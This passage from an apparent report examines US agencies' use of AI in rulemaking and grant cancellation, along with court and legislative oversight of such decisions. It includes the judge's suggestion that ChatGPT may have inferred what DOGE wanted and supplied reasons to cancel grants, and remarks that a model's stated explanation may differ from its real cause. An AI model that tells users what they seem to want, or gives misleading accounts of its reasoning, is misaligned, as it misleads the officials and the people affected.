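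The proposal gives businesses, reporters and members of Congress notice while the agency can still back down. Comments give officials facts they may not have, such as a railway's evidence that a new valve fails in the cold. The agency has to reply, so it can't ignore that evidence, and an official who struggles to answer it may tell her managers that the rule is wrong. In the final rule, the agency gives reasons that a court can check.

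Agencies don't have to follow the majority of comments, though. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters.

All this can take months or years, and academics have long complained that it makes agencies too slow. But it slows repeals as well as new rules, so a president can't normally cancel his predecessor's regulations with a signature.

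The Trump administration has looked for ways around public comment. In April 2025 the president told agencies to repeal plainly unlawful rules without taking comments, using an exception for "good cause", and the budget office repeated the instruction in October (Notice & Comment, *Trump Regulatory Policy*, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reported that agencies were repeatedly disregarding the comment process. In one case, Trump declared that loosening limits on showerhead water flow needed no comment period because he was ordering it.

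None of these shortcuts requires AI, and courts may reject them. An agency using AI could instead go through every step and still finish quickly.

### DOGE's list of rules to delete

In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained slides in which DOGE proposed to repeal half of all federal regulations. Its "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" would review about 200,000 rules and mark some 100,000 for deletion. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* noted that agencies were supposed to finish their lists by 1 September. DOGE wanted to finish the whole process by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's return to office.

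The tool looked for rules that no statute requires. That category is much larger than the set of illegal or useless rules, because Congress often allows an agency to regulate without requiring it to. The tool's list could easily include a sensible safety standard.

James Burnham, formerly DOGE's chief lawyer, defended the idea, arguing that a president has limited time and AI is a logical way to make progress within it. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, the slides also said that each agency's policy and legal teams would make all the decisions. But Ascher and Lewis point out in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. If each of the 100,000 rules had its own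 proposal, ten people could review them all in about a year. If a proposal drew 165,000 comments, all of them together would get less than half an hour of attention.

According to the slides, the tool had been used to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, and to write "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that AI had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations, or more. One said it had wrongly flagged a rule in several places as going beyond the statute (Lambert, *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*). FedScoop later saw a presentation given at HUD on SweetREX, which may be the same tool. SweetREX was named after a DOGE associate, Christopher Sweet, and meant for the "extermination" of housing rules.

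These decisions were recommendations, and HUD would still have had to propose each repeal. Ascher and Lewis wrote in early 2026 that the expected large number of proposals had not reached the White House office that reviews them. The clearest result so far concerns guidance documents, which agencies can usually withdraw without public comment. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes records in which the Department of Veterans Affairs confirmed using AI to repeal guidance that did not fit the administration's priorities.

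### Twenty minutes for a draft

The Transportation Department planned to use AI to write rules, including new ones. In December 2025, it showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini model could produce a proposed rule in minutes, ProPublica reported. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work. "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues. "We want good enough." He wanted drafts to be ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea.

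At the demonstration, Gemini wrote something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulation itself, the only part that would have had legal force. The presenter showed little concern that Gemini might make things up, because the department's staff would check its drafts. One employee recalled him saying that most of the introductory text in these documents is just "word salad". But an agency uses that text to give its reasons and, in a final rule, to answer its critics, so an official who dismisses it as filler is treating those reasons as if they don't matter much.

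Staff worried that mistakes could cause accidents. Better models will make fewer mistakes, and an experienced rule writer could catch many of the rest. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers.

It is hard to tell how many rules AI has drafted. The law professor Bridget Dooling writes that AI-drafted regulation is "no longer hypothetical", but that agencies don't say which rules they used it for, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). One employee told ProPublica that the Transportation Department had used AI on a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished at the time. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a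 tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents. HUD has withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE used AI to choose regulations there, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

### Who reads the comments?

Agencies have used software to sort public comments for years, and this is the least controversial use of AI in rulemaking. Contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that AI now does the sorting quickly and rather effectively.

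The EPA says that it may use AI to find the substantive points in comments, group them by theme and write summaries, but that people draft the replies. It announced this while rushing to repeal, among other things, its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a rule, opposes it or is neutral, and the Transportation Department's AI also detects sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Sentiment is an odd thing to measure if comments aren't votes, because a problem that a commenter reports matters just as much whether or not the commenter likes the rule.

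A sorting tool also makes it easier to ignore commenters. Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned that officials could tell AI to discard every comment that mentions race or gender. He had in mind DOGE's use of ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants linked to diversity. Aida imagines an agency instructing its AI to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A junior official given the same order may start to have doubts while writing the rebuttal. Nobody has documented an agency doing either of these things, but outsiders would struggle to notice if one did.

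Human officials aren't always open-minded either. Some scholars argue that agencies become so attached to a proposal before they publish it that comments barely influence them, although Aida doubts the evidence is conclusive. A model with neutral instructions might treat an objection more fairly than an official who has spent two years on the draft. An agency that wanted honest criticism of its plans could use AI to get more of it.

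### Comments from nobody

Fake public comments were a problem before chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and received more than 20 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that most were fake, including many submitted under real people's names without their consent. The fakes came from both supporters and opponents of the repeal. The commission repealed the rules that December, so the fake comments probably did more to discredit the process than to change the outcome.

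Most agencies take comments through another website, Regulations.gov. According to *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), agencies published an average of about 279,000 comments a year there from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few controversial rules account for much of the growth. The increase began years before the public had chatbots, and advocacy groups can fill a comment file with form letters, so it is not evidence of AI use.

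Until September 2026, people could fake support on Regulations.gov without writing anything. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. A maintenance order for one type of Airbus still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted.

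Inflated totals can mislead the press, but they have little legal effect. According to Brookings, the laws on rulemaking generally don't let agencies weigh public opinion, so most observers dismiss mass comment campaigns. Form letters are also fairly easy to handle. The EPA groups near-identical letters and posts one example with a count.

AI can write every letter in a comment campaign differently, so that the campaign looks like thousands of people writing independently. Officials have little evidence for telling the two apart. False evidence would do more harm than false popularity. A company could have AI produce 500 distinct technical objections, or accounts of a failed device from invented nurses, and the agency might have to answer every significant point. Opponents of any rule, including one that repeals an earlier rule, could use this tactic to delay it. The agency would then have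 a strong reason to let AI write the replies.

### Machines answering machines

At that point, the procedure might look better than it does now. A campaign group's model would write the objections, the agency's model would sort them and draft courteous, detailed replies, and an official would approve the result in an afternoon. The public file would suggest a thorough consultation, with more individual answers than human staff could have written. But no one who could change the rule would have thought about the objections, and the railway's letter about the valve would have got the same treatment as the invented ones. Aida calls this a "total pretense".

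The procedure worked as a check partly because writing took effort. An agency that published 200 pages of replies had almost certainly made someone think about the criticisms, and a person who sent a detailed letter usually cared about the outcome. Aida argues that the law treats writing as a sign that someone has engaged with the argument, and that AI lets people produce it with little effort.

AI could also improve consultation. A small team can't read 164,000 comments carefully, but a model could find the one letter with new evidence and make it more likely that an official sees it. Commenters could gain even more. Few tenants have time to read a long housing proposal, but AI could show a tenant which paragraph would raise her rent and help her explain why. Her comment would then be more like the well-supported kind the EPA asks for than the form letter she might otherwise have signed.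 The National Academy of Public Administration argues that publishing rules in machine-readable form would help people find the parts that concern them. In *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI*, McLaughlin and Scacchi describe a database, built with AI, that links every part of the federal regulations to the statute behind it. The Pacific Legal Foundation built it to question agencies' authority, but people defending a rule could use the same links to show that Congress had authorised it.

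Whether a real person has something to report therefore matters more than whether AI wrote the comment. Someone in government with the power to change the rule needs to read the best objections in full, and an agency could require this even if it lets AI sort the comments. Aida suggests that agencies should at least disclose when they use AI in this process, and perhaps disclose the prompts too. Disclosing the prompts would put any instruction to reject all criticism on the public record.

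AI's speed also weakens one argument for reform. Critics who want a simpler rulemaking procedure say the current one takes up too much of agencies' time. If AI can do the paperwork in an afternoon, Congress has less reason to replace the procedure, even if following it no longer makes anyone think through the rules.

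## Can courts restrain decisions made with AI?

An agency's published reasons matter most when somebody sues, because a judge then decides whether they are good enough. Judges have already ruled against several governments that relied on software to make decisions about people. Plaintiffs usually had less trouble with the law than with finding out how the software had worked and getting a ruling while it could still help them.

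### What a court needs

A federal court can review the government's conduct only if a plaintiff has standing, which means that the government has concretely injured her and a ruling could help. A scholar who loses a grant has standing. In 2025 three scholarly associations sued over cuts at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research in subjects such as history and philosophy. The judge let them challenge cancelled grants but dismissed other claims for lack of standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. According to ACLS (2026), one of the three, the American Council of Learned Societies, is appealing over closed offices and programmes. AI could make standing harder to establish, because a person may never learn that a model moved her down a list.

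The plaintiff also needs a decision that the law allows her to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue over the final actions of an "agency". The government has argued that DOGE only advises the president and so isn't an agency under the freedom of information law, which would probably put it outside this Act too. In another case, the government called DOGE an agency so that DOGE could lend staff to other departments. The judge in that case said the government treated DOGE as an agency when that was convenient but not when it was burdensome.

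Next, the judge needs the administrative record, meaning the documents and reasons the agency had when it decided. She uses it to decide whether the agency's choice was "arbitrary and capricious," not whether she would have made the same one. To pass this test, the agency must have looked at the relevant facts, considered the important aspects of the problem, and given an explanation that connects the facts to the decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court used the test against the Reagan administration, which had repealed a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags without considering whether to require airbags alone. The agency's reasons must also be the real ones. In 2019 the Court rejected the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. This requirement will matter more as AI gets better at writing respectable reasons for decisions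 that officials made on other grounds.

For forty years judges also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under the 1984 case *Chevron*. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote that decision, admitted during the justices' deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," according to Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). The Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An executive that uses AI to search old statutes for convenient readings therefore gains less than it would have under *Chevron*. But judges still largely defer to agencies on facts and policy, and an agency will usually present a model's output as a fact, such as how many hours of care a disabled man needs.

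Finally, the court needs a remedy that arrives in time and covers the people affected. Until 2025, a single district judge could issue an order blocking a policy nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA*, a dispute over the president's order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that judges probably lack the power to extend such orders beyond the plaintiffs. It left class actions available, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and did not decide whether judges can still set aside an agency's rule for everybody under the Administrative Procedure Act. If a claimant sues alone and wins, the ruling may now do nothing for thousands of others whom the same software refused.

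### The humanities grants

Judge Colleen McMahon in New York issued the fullest American ruling on a decision made with AI on 7 May 2026. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

Congress gave the NEH's chair the power to award these grants. Panels of experts first review the applications, and the chair must normally wait for the advice of a council of private citizens chosen for their knowledge of the humanities. One official who had worked at the agency for about two decades could remember it ending only a couple of grants early, both because the recipient had broken the terms.

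Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the NEH's leaders on 12 March 2025. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants before joining the administration. The NEH's staff had already rated grants from the Biden years by how closely they touched on subjects the president had ordered agencies to stop funding, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he gave ChatGPT each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no and explain briefly. He didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

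ChatGPT linked the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra to DEI, saying that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion. Fox copied such explanations into the lists he sent to the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, who did not know ChatGPT had written them. McDonald replied that projects should continue where the explanation showed no connection to DEI, but he conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE sent the termination notices in McDonald's name from an email account outside the agency. About 40 Biden-era grants survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

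ChatGPT probably saved little time. Fox's spreadsheet held about 1,160 descriptions, and a person reading one a minute would have finished in about 20 hours. ChatGPT mattered more because it wrote a reason for each cancellation, which made a hurried list look like a review. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally moved quickly to stop officials "dragging their feet on cancellations".

### What McMahon decided

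McMahon held that the government had violated the First Amendment. A new administration can choose what to fund in the future, but it can't take back grants because it dislikes the views they express. DOGE had marked 1,057 grants as DEI and ended them for that reason. It had ended others because the Biden administration had awarded them, and McMahon considered this a penalty for political association.

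The government had also denied people equal protection of the law. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) quotes McMahon as writing that DOGE had used "the mere presence of particular, protected characteristics" to disqualify grants. Fox testified that a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust was inherently related to DEI because it concerned "marginalized female voices".

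She also held that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. Congress had given that authority to the NEH's chair, and a presidential order can't transfer it to someone else. This holding is the most useful one for anyone worried about AI in government, because a court needs to determine only who made the decision and whether a statute let them make it, without proof of a bad motive.

The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She also thought it wouldn't be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied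 them. That is speculation, and the words "at all" in Fox's question may explain most of the strange answers.

McMahon's reasoning does not depend on the AI's mistakes. A better model would have left the Boston Pops alone, but cancelling the Holocaust documentary for its viewpoint would still have been unconstitutional. Fox also made the plaintiffs' case unusually easy to prove by putting the forbidden criterion in his prompt. If he had asked a model to score each project's value to the public, and adjusted the instructions until the projects he disliked came last, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to prove why their grants ended.

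### What discovery added

The government first gave the court 27 documents and said they were the whole record. None showed who had chosen the grants or how, and none mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to produce more documents and to let the plaintiffs question officials under oath. About 3,700 more documents arrived in January. The government withheld another 96 as privileged, and McMahon ordered it to hand those over too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

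This evidence changed the result. In July 2025, before the plaintiffs had seen it, McMahon already thought they would probably win on their free speech claim, but not on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. An email in which McDonald conceded that the decision was DOGE's helped reverse her view on the second claim. The plaintiffs added the equal protection claim only after they had the spreadsheets and Fox's testimony.

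Most people who challenge a federal agency don't get this kind of evidence, because judges usually accept the record the agency provides. An agency that leaves out the prompts may never have to explain them unless the plaintiffs can show that something is missing.

### Thirteen months

DOGE took about three weeks to choose and cancel the grants, and the plaintiffs waited 13 months for a final judgment. By then, the historian Benjamin Holtzman's grant period had been over for eight months. He had been unable to teach during it because the grant's terms forbade other work. Lee Jasperse, a literature scholar, had lost an entire fellowship. McMahon's July 2025 order stopped the NEH from giving the money to anyone else, but it did not require the agency to pay the grantees.

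Her final judgment doesn't order payment either. The Tucker Act sends most claims for money under a government contract to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order the government to stop doing something. The administration argues that grants are contracts, so challenges to their cancellation belong in that court. McMahon disagreed because these plaintiffs were enforcing the Constitution and a statute, not the terms of a grant.

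The argument has had some success elsewhere. *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (Waldman, 2025) reported that a judge had found the government's directives on medical research grants arbitrary and capricious. That August the Supreme Court blocked the part of the judge's order that restored the grants, but left in place the part that struck down the guidance behind the cancellations. Because of such rulings, McMahon didn't decide whether DOGE's cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. That test is the ordinary safeguard against nonsensical reasons, and ChatGPT's explanation for the Boston Pops would almost certainly have failed it, but the rulings left its use in such cases in doubt.

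The government appealed in July 2026. Payment is also unresolved in other cases. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reported that an appeals court had stopped a freeze on thousands of grants but said it couldn't force agencies to pay them out. *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (Harvard Magazine, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the government's lawyers were still focusing on which court had jurisdiction over Harvard's research funding case.

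### Earlier rulings on government algorithms

Judges had dealt with simpler software before, and in several cases the government lost because it could not or would not explain its system.

Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many had their support cut. When they sued in 2012, the state called the formula a trade secret. A judge ordered the state to disclose it. The formula was a spreadsheet built on such poor data that the state had discarded about two thirds of the records. In 2016 the court held that Idaho had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee that people get notice and a fair chance to object before the government takes something from them.

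Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar case from West Virginia. A contractor's secret algorithm cut a disabled woman's annual support from $130,000 to $72,000, so she could no longer stay in her family's home. A judge ruled for her because nobody could tell her which factors the algorithm used or why it had reached that figure.

In Houston, the school district used a company's software to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and could dismiss teachers over the results. The company kept its method secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. Teachers sued, and in 2017 a judge rejected most of their claims but let the due process claim go to trial. He thought the company could keep its method secret and the district could stop using it for dismissals. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to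 dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

A court in The Hague went further in February 2020, when it struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government had refused to disclose how SyRI assessed risk, arguing that cheats would learn to avoid detection. The court ruled that the legislation was not transparent enough to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. The civil society groups that sued did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone.

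These judges didn't need to understand the software, because they could treat a decision that nobody would explain as unlawful. That makes opacity less of an obstacle. But American due process mainly protects people who stand to lose something they already have, such as a job or a benefit. It does little for someone a model selects for an audit. Disclosure also helps less with a large language model than with Idaho's spreadsheet, because even an expert can't find the reason for a decision in the model's files. Lawyers will need the prompts, the inputs and the answers, as they did in the NEH case.

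### Finishing before the judge can act

Some harm is done before a court can stop it. In March 2025, Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador. The planes continued, and the government argued that his order didn't cover flights that had already left the United States. Similarly, a judge can order officials to delete copied data but can't easily confirm that no other copies exist.

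An agency can also withdraw an action before the courts finish reviewing it. The D.C. Circuit lifted a block on a wide freeze of grants and loans because the budget office had rescinded the memo ordering it, leaving nothing to decide, Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reported. Another appeals court ruled that the administration's 2025 pause in grant funding was arbitrary and capricious, but not until March 2026, according to the law firm Feldesman (2026). Even after losing, an agency can often make the same decision again with a better justification. AI makes this faster, because a model could write 1,400 individual justifications in an afternoon. McMahon tried to prevent a repeat by forbidding the government to end the grants again on the same or similar grounds.

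The volume of decisions is also a problem. Suppose a system decides a million benefit claims a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them. If one in a hundred of the people wrongly refused sues, the courts get 200 cases, and the other 19,800 people get nothing unless a judge rules on the system itself.

Automation may make that kind of ruling easier to get. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart as a class, largely because local managers had decided their pay and promotions. McMahon found that case different because a few people had used one process on all the grants, and her judgment covers the whole class. When a government replaces thousands of officials with one model, it likewise turns thousands of separate disputes into one. After *CASA*, this could be the most important legal advantage that AI gives people who challenge its use.

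Every remedy still depends on the executive obeying the court. Judges can hold officials in contempt, but the marshals who enforce court orders work for the Justice Department. Judges also rely on the government to tell them what it has done. In the Social Security case, DOGE staff kept access to personal data after a judge had barred it, and the court learned of this only months later. AI could help a willing government comply faster, since it could correct one system instead of retraining a workforce. But if AI replaced officials, there would be fewer people who might tell a judge that the government was disobeying an order.

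### Would logged decisions be easier to review?

Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI could make government easier to oversee. In his account, new technology has repeatedly forced governments to rely on experts whose reasoning courts and voters could not follow. The result was legal compromises, which he calls settlements: expert commissions for the railways, the Administrative Procedure Act after the New Deal, and deference to agencies on complex science. Under each, judges mostly checked procedure because they couldn't check the substance. Procedural requirements then grew. For example, revising one number in an air pollution standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

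Caputo reads *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* as attempts to return decisions to institutions that the public can identify, but with a loss of expertise. He proposes a fourth settlement instead, in which AI helps outsiders understand complicated decisions so that agencies don't have to become simple. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, versions, tests and monitoring, as part of the administrative record. If changing a model amounted to changing a rule, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing rules. Courts would give weight to an agency's decisions if it had properly audited its tools for accuracy and fairness.

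The NEH case partly supports this, because a spreadsheet preserved ChatGPT's answer for every project along with the exact question. An official who had skimmed the same descriptions and typed "cancel" might have left no explanation to review. With software, it is also possible to change "Jewish" to "Dutch" in a description, ask again, and see whether the answer changes, which no court can do with a person. And if DOGE had kept a dossier, the plaintiffs could have learned about the use of ChatGPT in May 2025 instead of January 2026.

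But a log helps only if the government hands it over. In this case it did so under a court order, after wrongly claiming the record was complete. A model's explanation may also differ from what caused its answer. Officials invent reasons after the fact too, but a model can do it thousands of times without pause. Caputo hopes research on the inner workings of models will eventually let courts verify what a system relied on, but he presents this as speculative.

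His proposal on audits is the riskiest. Even if an audit had shown that ChatGPT identified DEI projects with 99% accuracy, the cancellations would still have been unconstitutional, because the fault lay in the question officials asked it. Judges would need to examine the instructions for themselves. They would also need to know how officials settled on those instructions, and records of that are easier to lose. Fox and Cavanaugh used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically. Both said they had used it only for logistics and brief updates, and McMahon imposed no penalty because the plaintiffs had won without the messages.

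## Can legislatures and auditors oversee an executive that uses AI?

Legislatures and auditors can act sooner than courts, which have to wait for someone to sue. A legislature can ask about a government AI system as soon as it hears of one, and an auditor can examine the system before it harms anyone, but both need the executive to answer their questions.

### How a legislature finds things out

Congress's strongest power is over money. An agency can spend only what Congress appropriates, often for a year at a time, so officials who want more funding have a reason to answer Congress's questions. Committees hold hearings and can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, though usually only if the majority agrees. Congress also writes reporting duties into statutes, such as the notice that agencies must send before they share records in a new way. Auditors,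 including the Government Accountability Office (GAO) outside the executive branch and inspectors general within it, supply facts that members have no time to gather.

To use any of these powers, a legislature has to overcome information asymmetry, because it must ask the executive what the executive is doing. A committee can't ask about a programme it has never heard of, and it often can't tell what an agency has left out of an answer. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly does little routine inspection, which they likened to police patrols, and relies more on complaints from citizens and interest groups, which they likened to fire alarms. Complaints, like lawsuits, depend on people learning that a model was involved.

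AI also changes what a committee has to ask for. Members could once call in the official who made a decision, but if a model made it, they need the model's prompts and inputs, as a court would. A request for an agency's "policy" may not produce them.

AI could also weaken the legislature's power over money. Suppose an official needs an hour to review a case, which costs $50. Reviewing a million cases costs $50 million, which an agency would probably have to request from Congress. If a model reviews them for 10 cents each, the total is $100,000, which the agency may be able to pay from an existing software contract.

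### How many people do the asking

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had about 3,500 employees in 2024. The 22 large agencies in its workforce study still employed about two million people in January 2026, or roughly 570 for each GAO employee. House and Senate committees, which do most of Congress's own investigating, have a little over 2,000 staff, who also work on legislation.

Auditors have always been heavily outnumbered, so they check samples. But Congress has also chosen to cut the staff who inform it. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut House committee staff by about a third. Congress also closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology since 1972 and had about 140 staff and $20 million a year. Critics said the office's reports arrived too late to be useful, and such delays would matter more with AI. GAO set up a technology team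 in 2019 that does some of the same work.

### What happened to the questions

The clearest test so far concerns the tool that marked veterans' contracts as "munchable". Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, asked the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in letters, at hearings and in dozens of emails which contracts it had cancelled. According to ProPublica, they said they had not received a single briefing, and that a list the department sent in May 2025 was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". The department said it had not cancelled services for veterans without a contingency plan. The senators then asked the department's inspector general to investigate. President Trump had dismissed the previous inspector general, Michael Missal, in January 2025.

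Lawmakers had similar trouble when Trump moved about 8,000 career jobs into Schedule Policy/Career. Wagner (2026) reported in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* that the administration had published so little information that outsiders struggled to determine the order's scope.

GAO did no better when it spent 18 months asking six agencies about DOGE's access to their systems. Two of them, including the VA, did not answer its questions. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reported that three others cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as their reasons. One of the three, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, added that GAO's requests showed "a fundamental lack of understanding of federal executive personnel management". GAO replied that it had routinely obtained this kind of information from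 these and other agencies and had kept it confidential.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service, made the most far-reaching objection. Its general counsel doubted that GAO could audit an agency at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee. The objection probably fails because the law lets GAO's head start an audit on their own initiative, though it has some basis, since the law also mentions requests from committees.

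GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue to get them. It has rarely sued, and in 2002 a judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force because GAO's head lacked standing. Agencies can also ignore auditors' recommendations. In April 2026, GAO made six recommendations to the Treasury bureau whose payment systems DOGE had entered, and by September the bureau had carried out none of them, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026).

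The senators wanted an accurate list of contracts, and GAO wanted to know who had been able to log in to which system. None of these requests failed because the AI was hard to understand.

### What auditors need to examine AI

Some requests would be harder to answer, even for an agency that wants to cooperate. GAO's 2021 framework for auditing AI covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. Auditors need to know who is responsible for a system and what it is for, where its data came from, how the agency tested it, and whether anyone checks it once it is in use.

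An auditor applying the framework to the VA's contract tool would have asked why the model was given only the opening of each contract, and whether anyone had compared its results with an expert's. But the tool was built so hastily that there may have been few tests to document. An auditor can report that evidence is missing, but can't determine without it how well the system worked.

### Parliaments

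In a parliamentary system the government usually controls the majority, so the legislature starts out weaker. *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*, a University of Birmingham article, predicts that AI will shift power further towards governments within a few years unless parliaments and courts can use similar technology. Its author is Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad. He is most worried about poorer countries, whose parliaments may lack the money and expertise to examine AI systems bought from other countries.

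De Vrieze offers a forecast without measurements. His main remedy, that parliaments use AI themselves, addresses only part of the problem. Parliaments that use AI mostly use it to transcribe debates, help draft amendments and sort submissions from the public. This saves staff time but doesn't help parliaments get documents from ministries. He also calls for training and stronger oversight, which come closer to addressing the problem.

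Two arrangements partly offset the government's majority in Britain's House of Commons. By convention an opposition member chairs the Public Accounts Committee, and the National Audit Office, which has a legal right to departments' records, supplies much of the committee's evidence. In 2024 the audit office surveyed government bodies about AI, and 37% of the 87 that replied were already using it. The committee then held its own inquiry and reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records of their algorithmic tools by January, although the government had told them to publish. The committee could see this gap because the register is public, but it could only recommend a remedy to a government that still had its majority.

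### The inspectors general

Congress created inspectors general in 1978, after Watergate. They are better placed than GAO to examine an agency's AI system because they work inside the agency and hear from its staff.

Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, citing "changing priorities". The total had reached nearly 20 by June 2026, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and proper reasons, and he had given neither. Eight sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She added that Trump could simply dismiss them again (Washington Times, 2025).

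The government argued that the law lets a president remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions". It said the duty to notify Congress is in a separate sentence and doesn't limit that power, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. This reading of the text is strained, since a notice that a president may skip would achieve nothing. The broader argument is better, because inspectors general work in the executive branch, and a president who has to answer for a department may want someone he trusts to investigate it. In 1981, Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general he had inherited, though he later rehired some.

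*Slaughter* strengthens that broader argument. If Congress can't require a good reason for removing a trade commissioner, it probably can't require one for removing an inspector general at a large department. Requiring 30 days' notice to Congress is a milder limit and might survive, but a president could argue that even this wait restricts his power to remove officials. If the requirement survives, its value depends on what Congress does in those 30 days.

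The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department lost 19% of its staff after the end of 2024, and the offices produced fewer reports. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) takes these findings from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit. The fall in staffing was steeper than the 11.3% across the 22 large agencies, although the periods differ slightly. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) also describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

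Vacancies are a less visible problem. In September 2026 GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reported that the Education Department had filled its inspector general's post temporarily for longer than the law allows. An acting inspector general who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the president.

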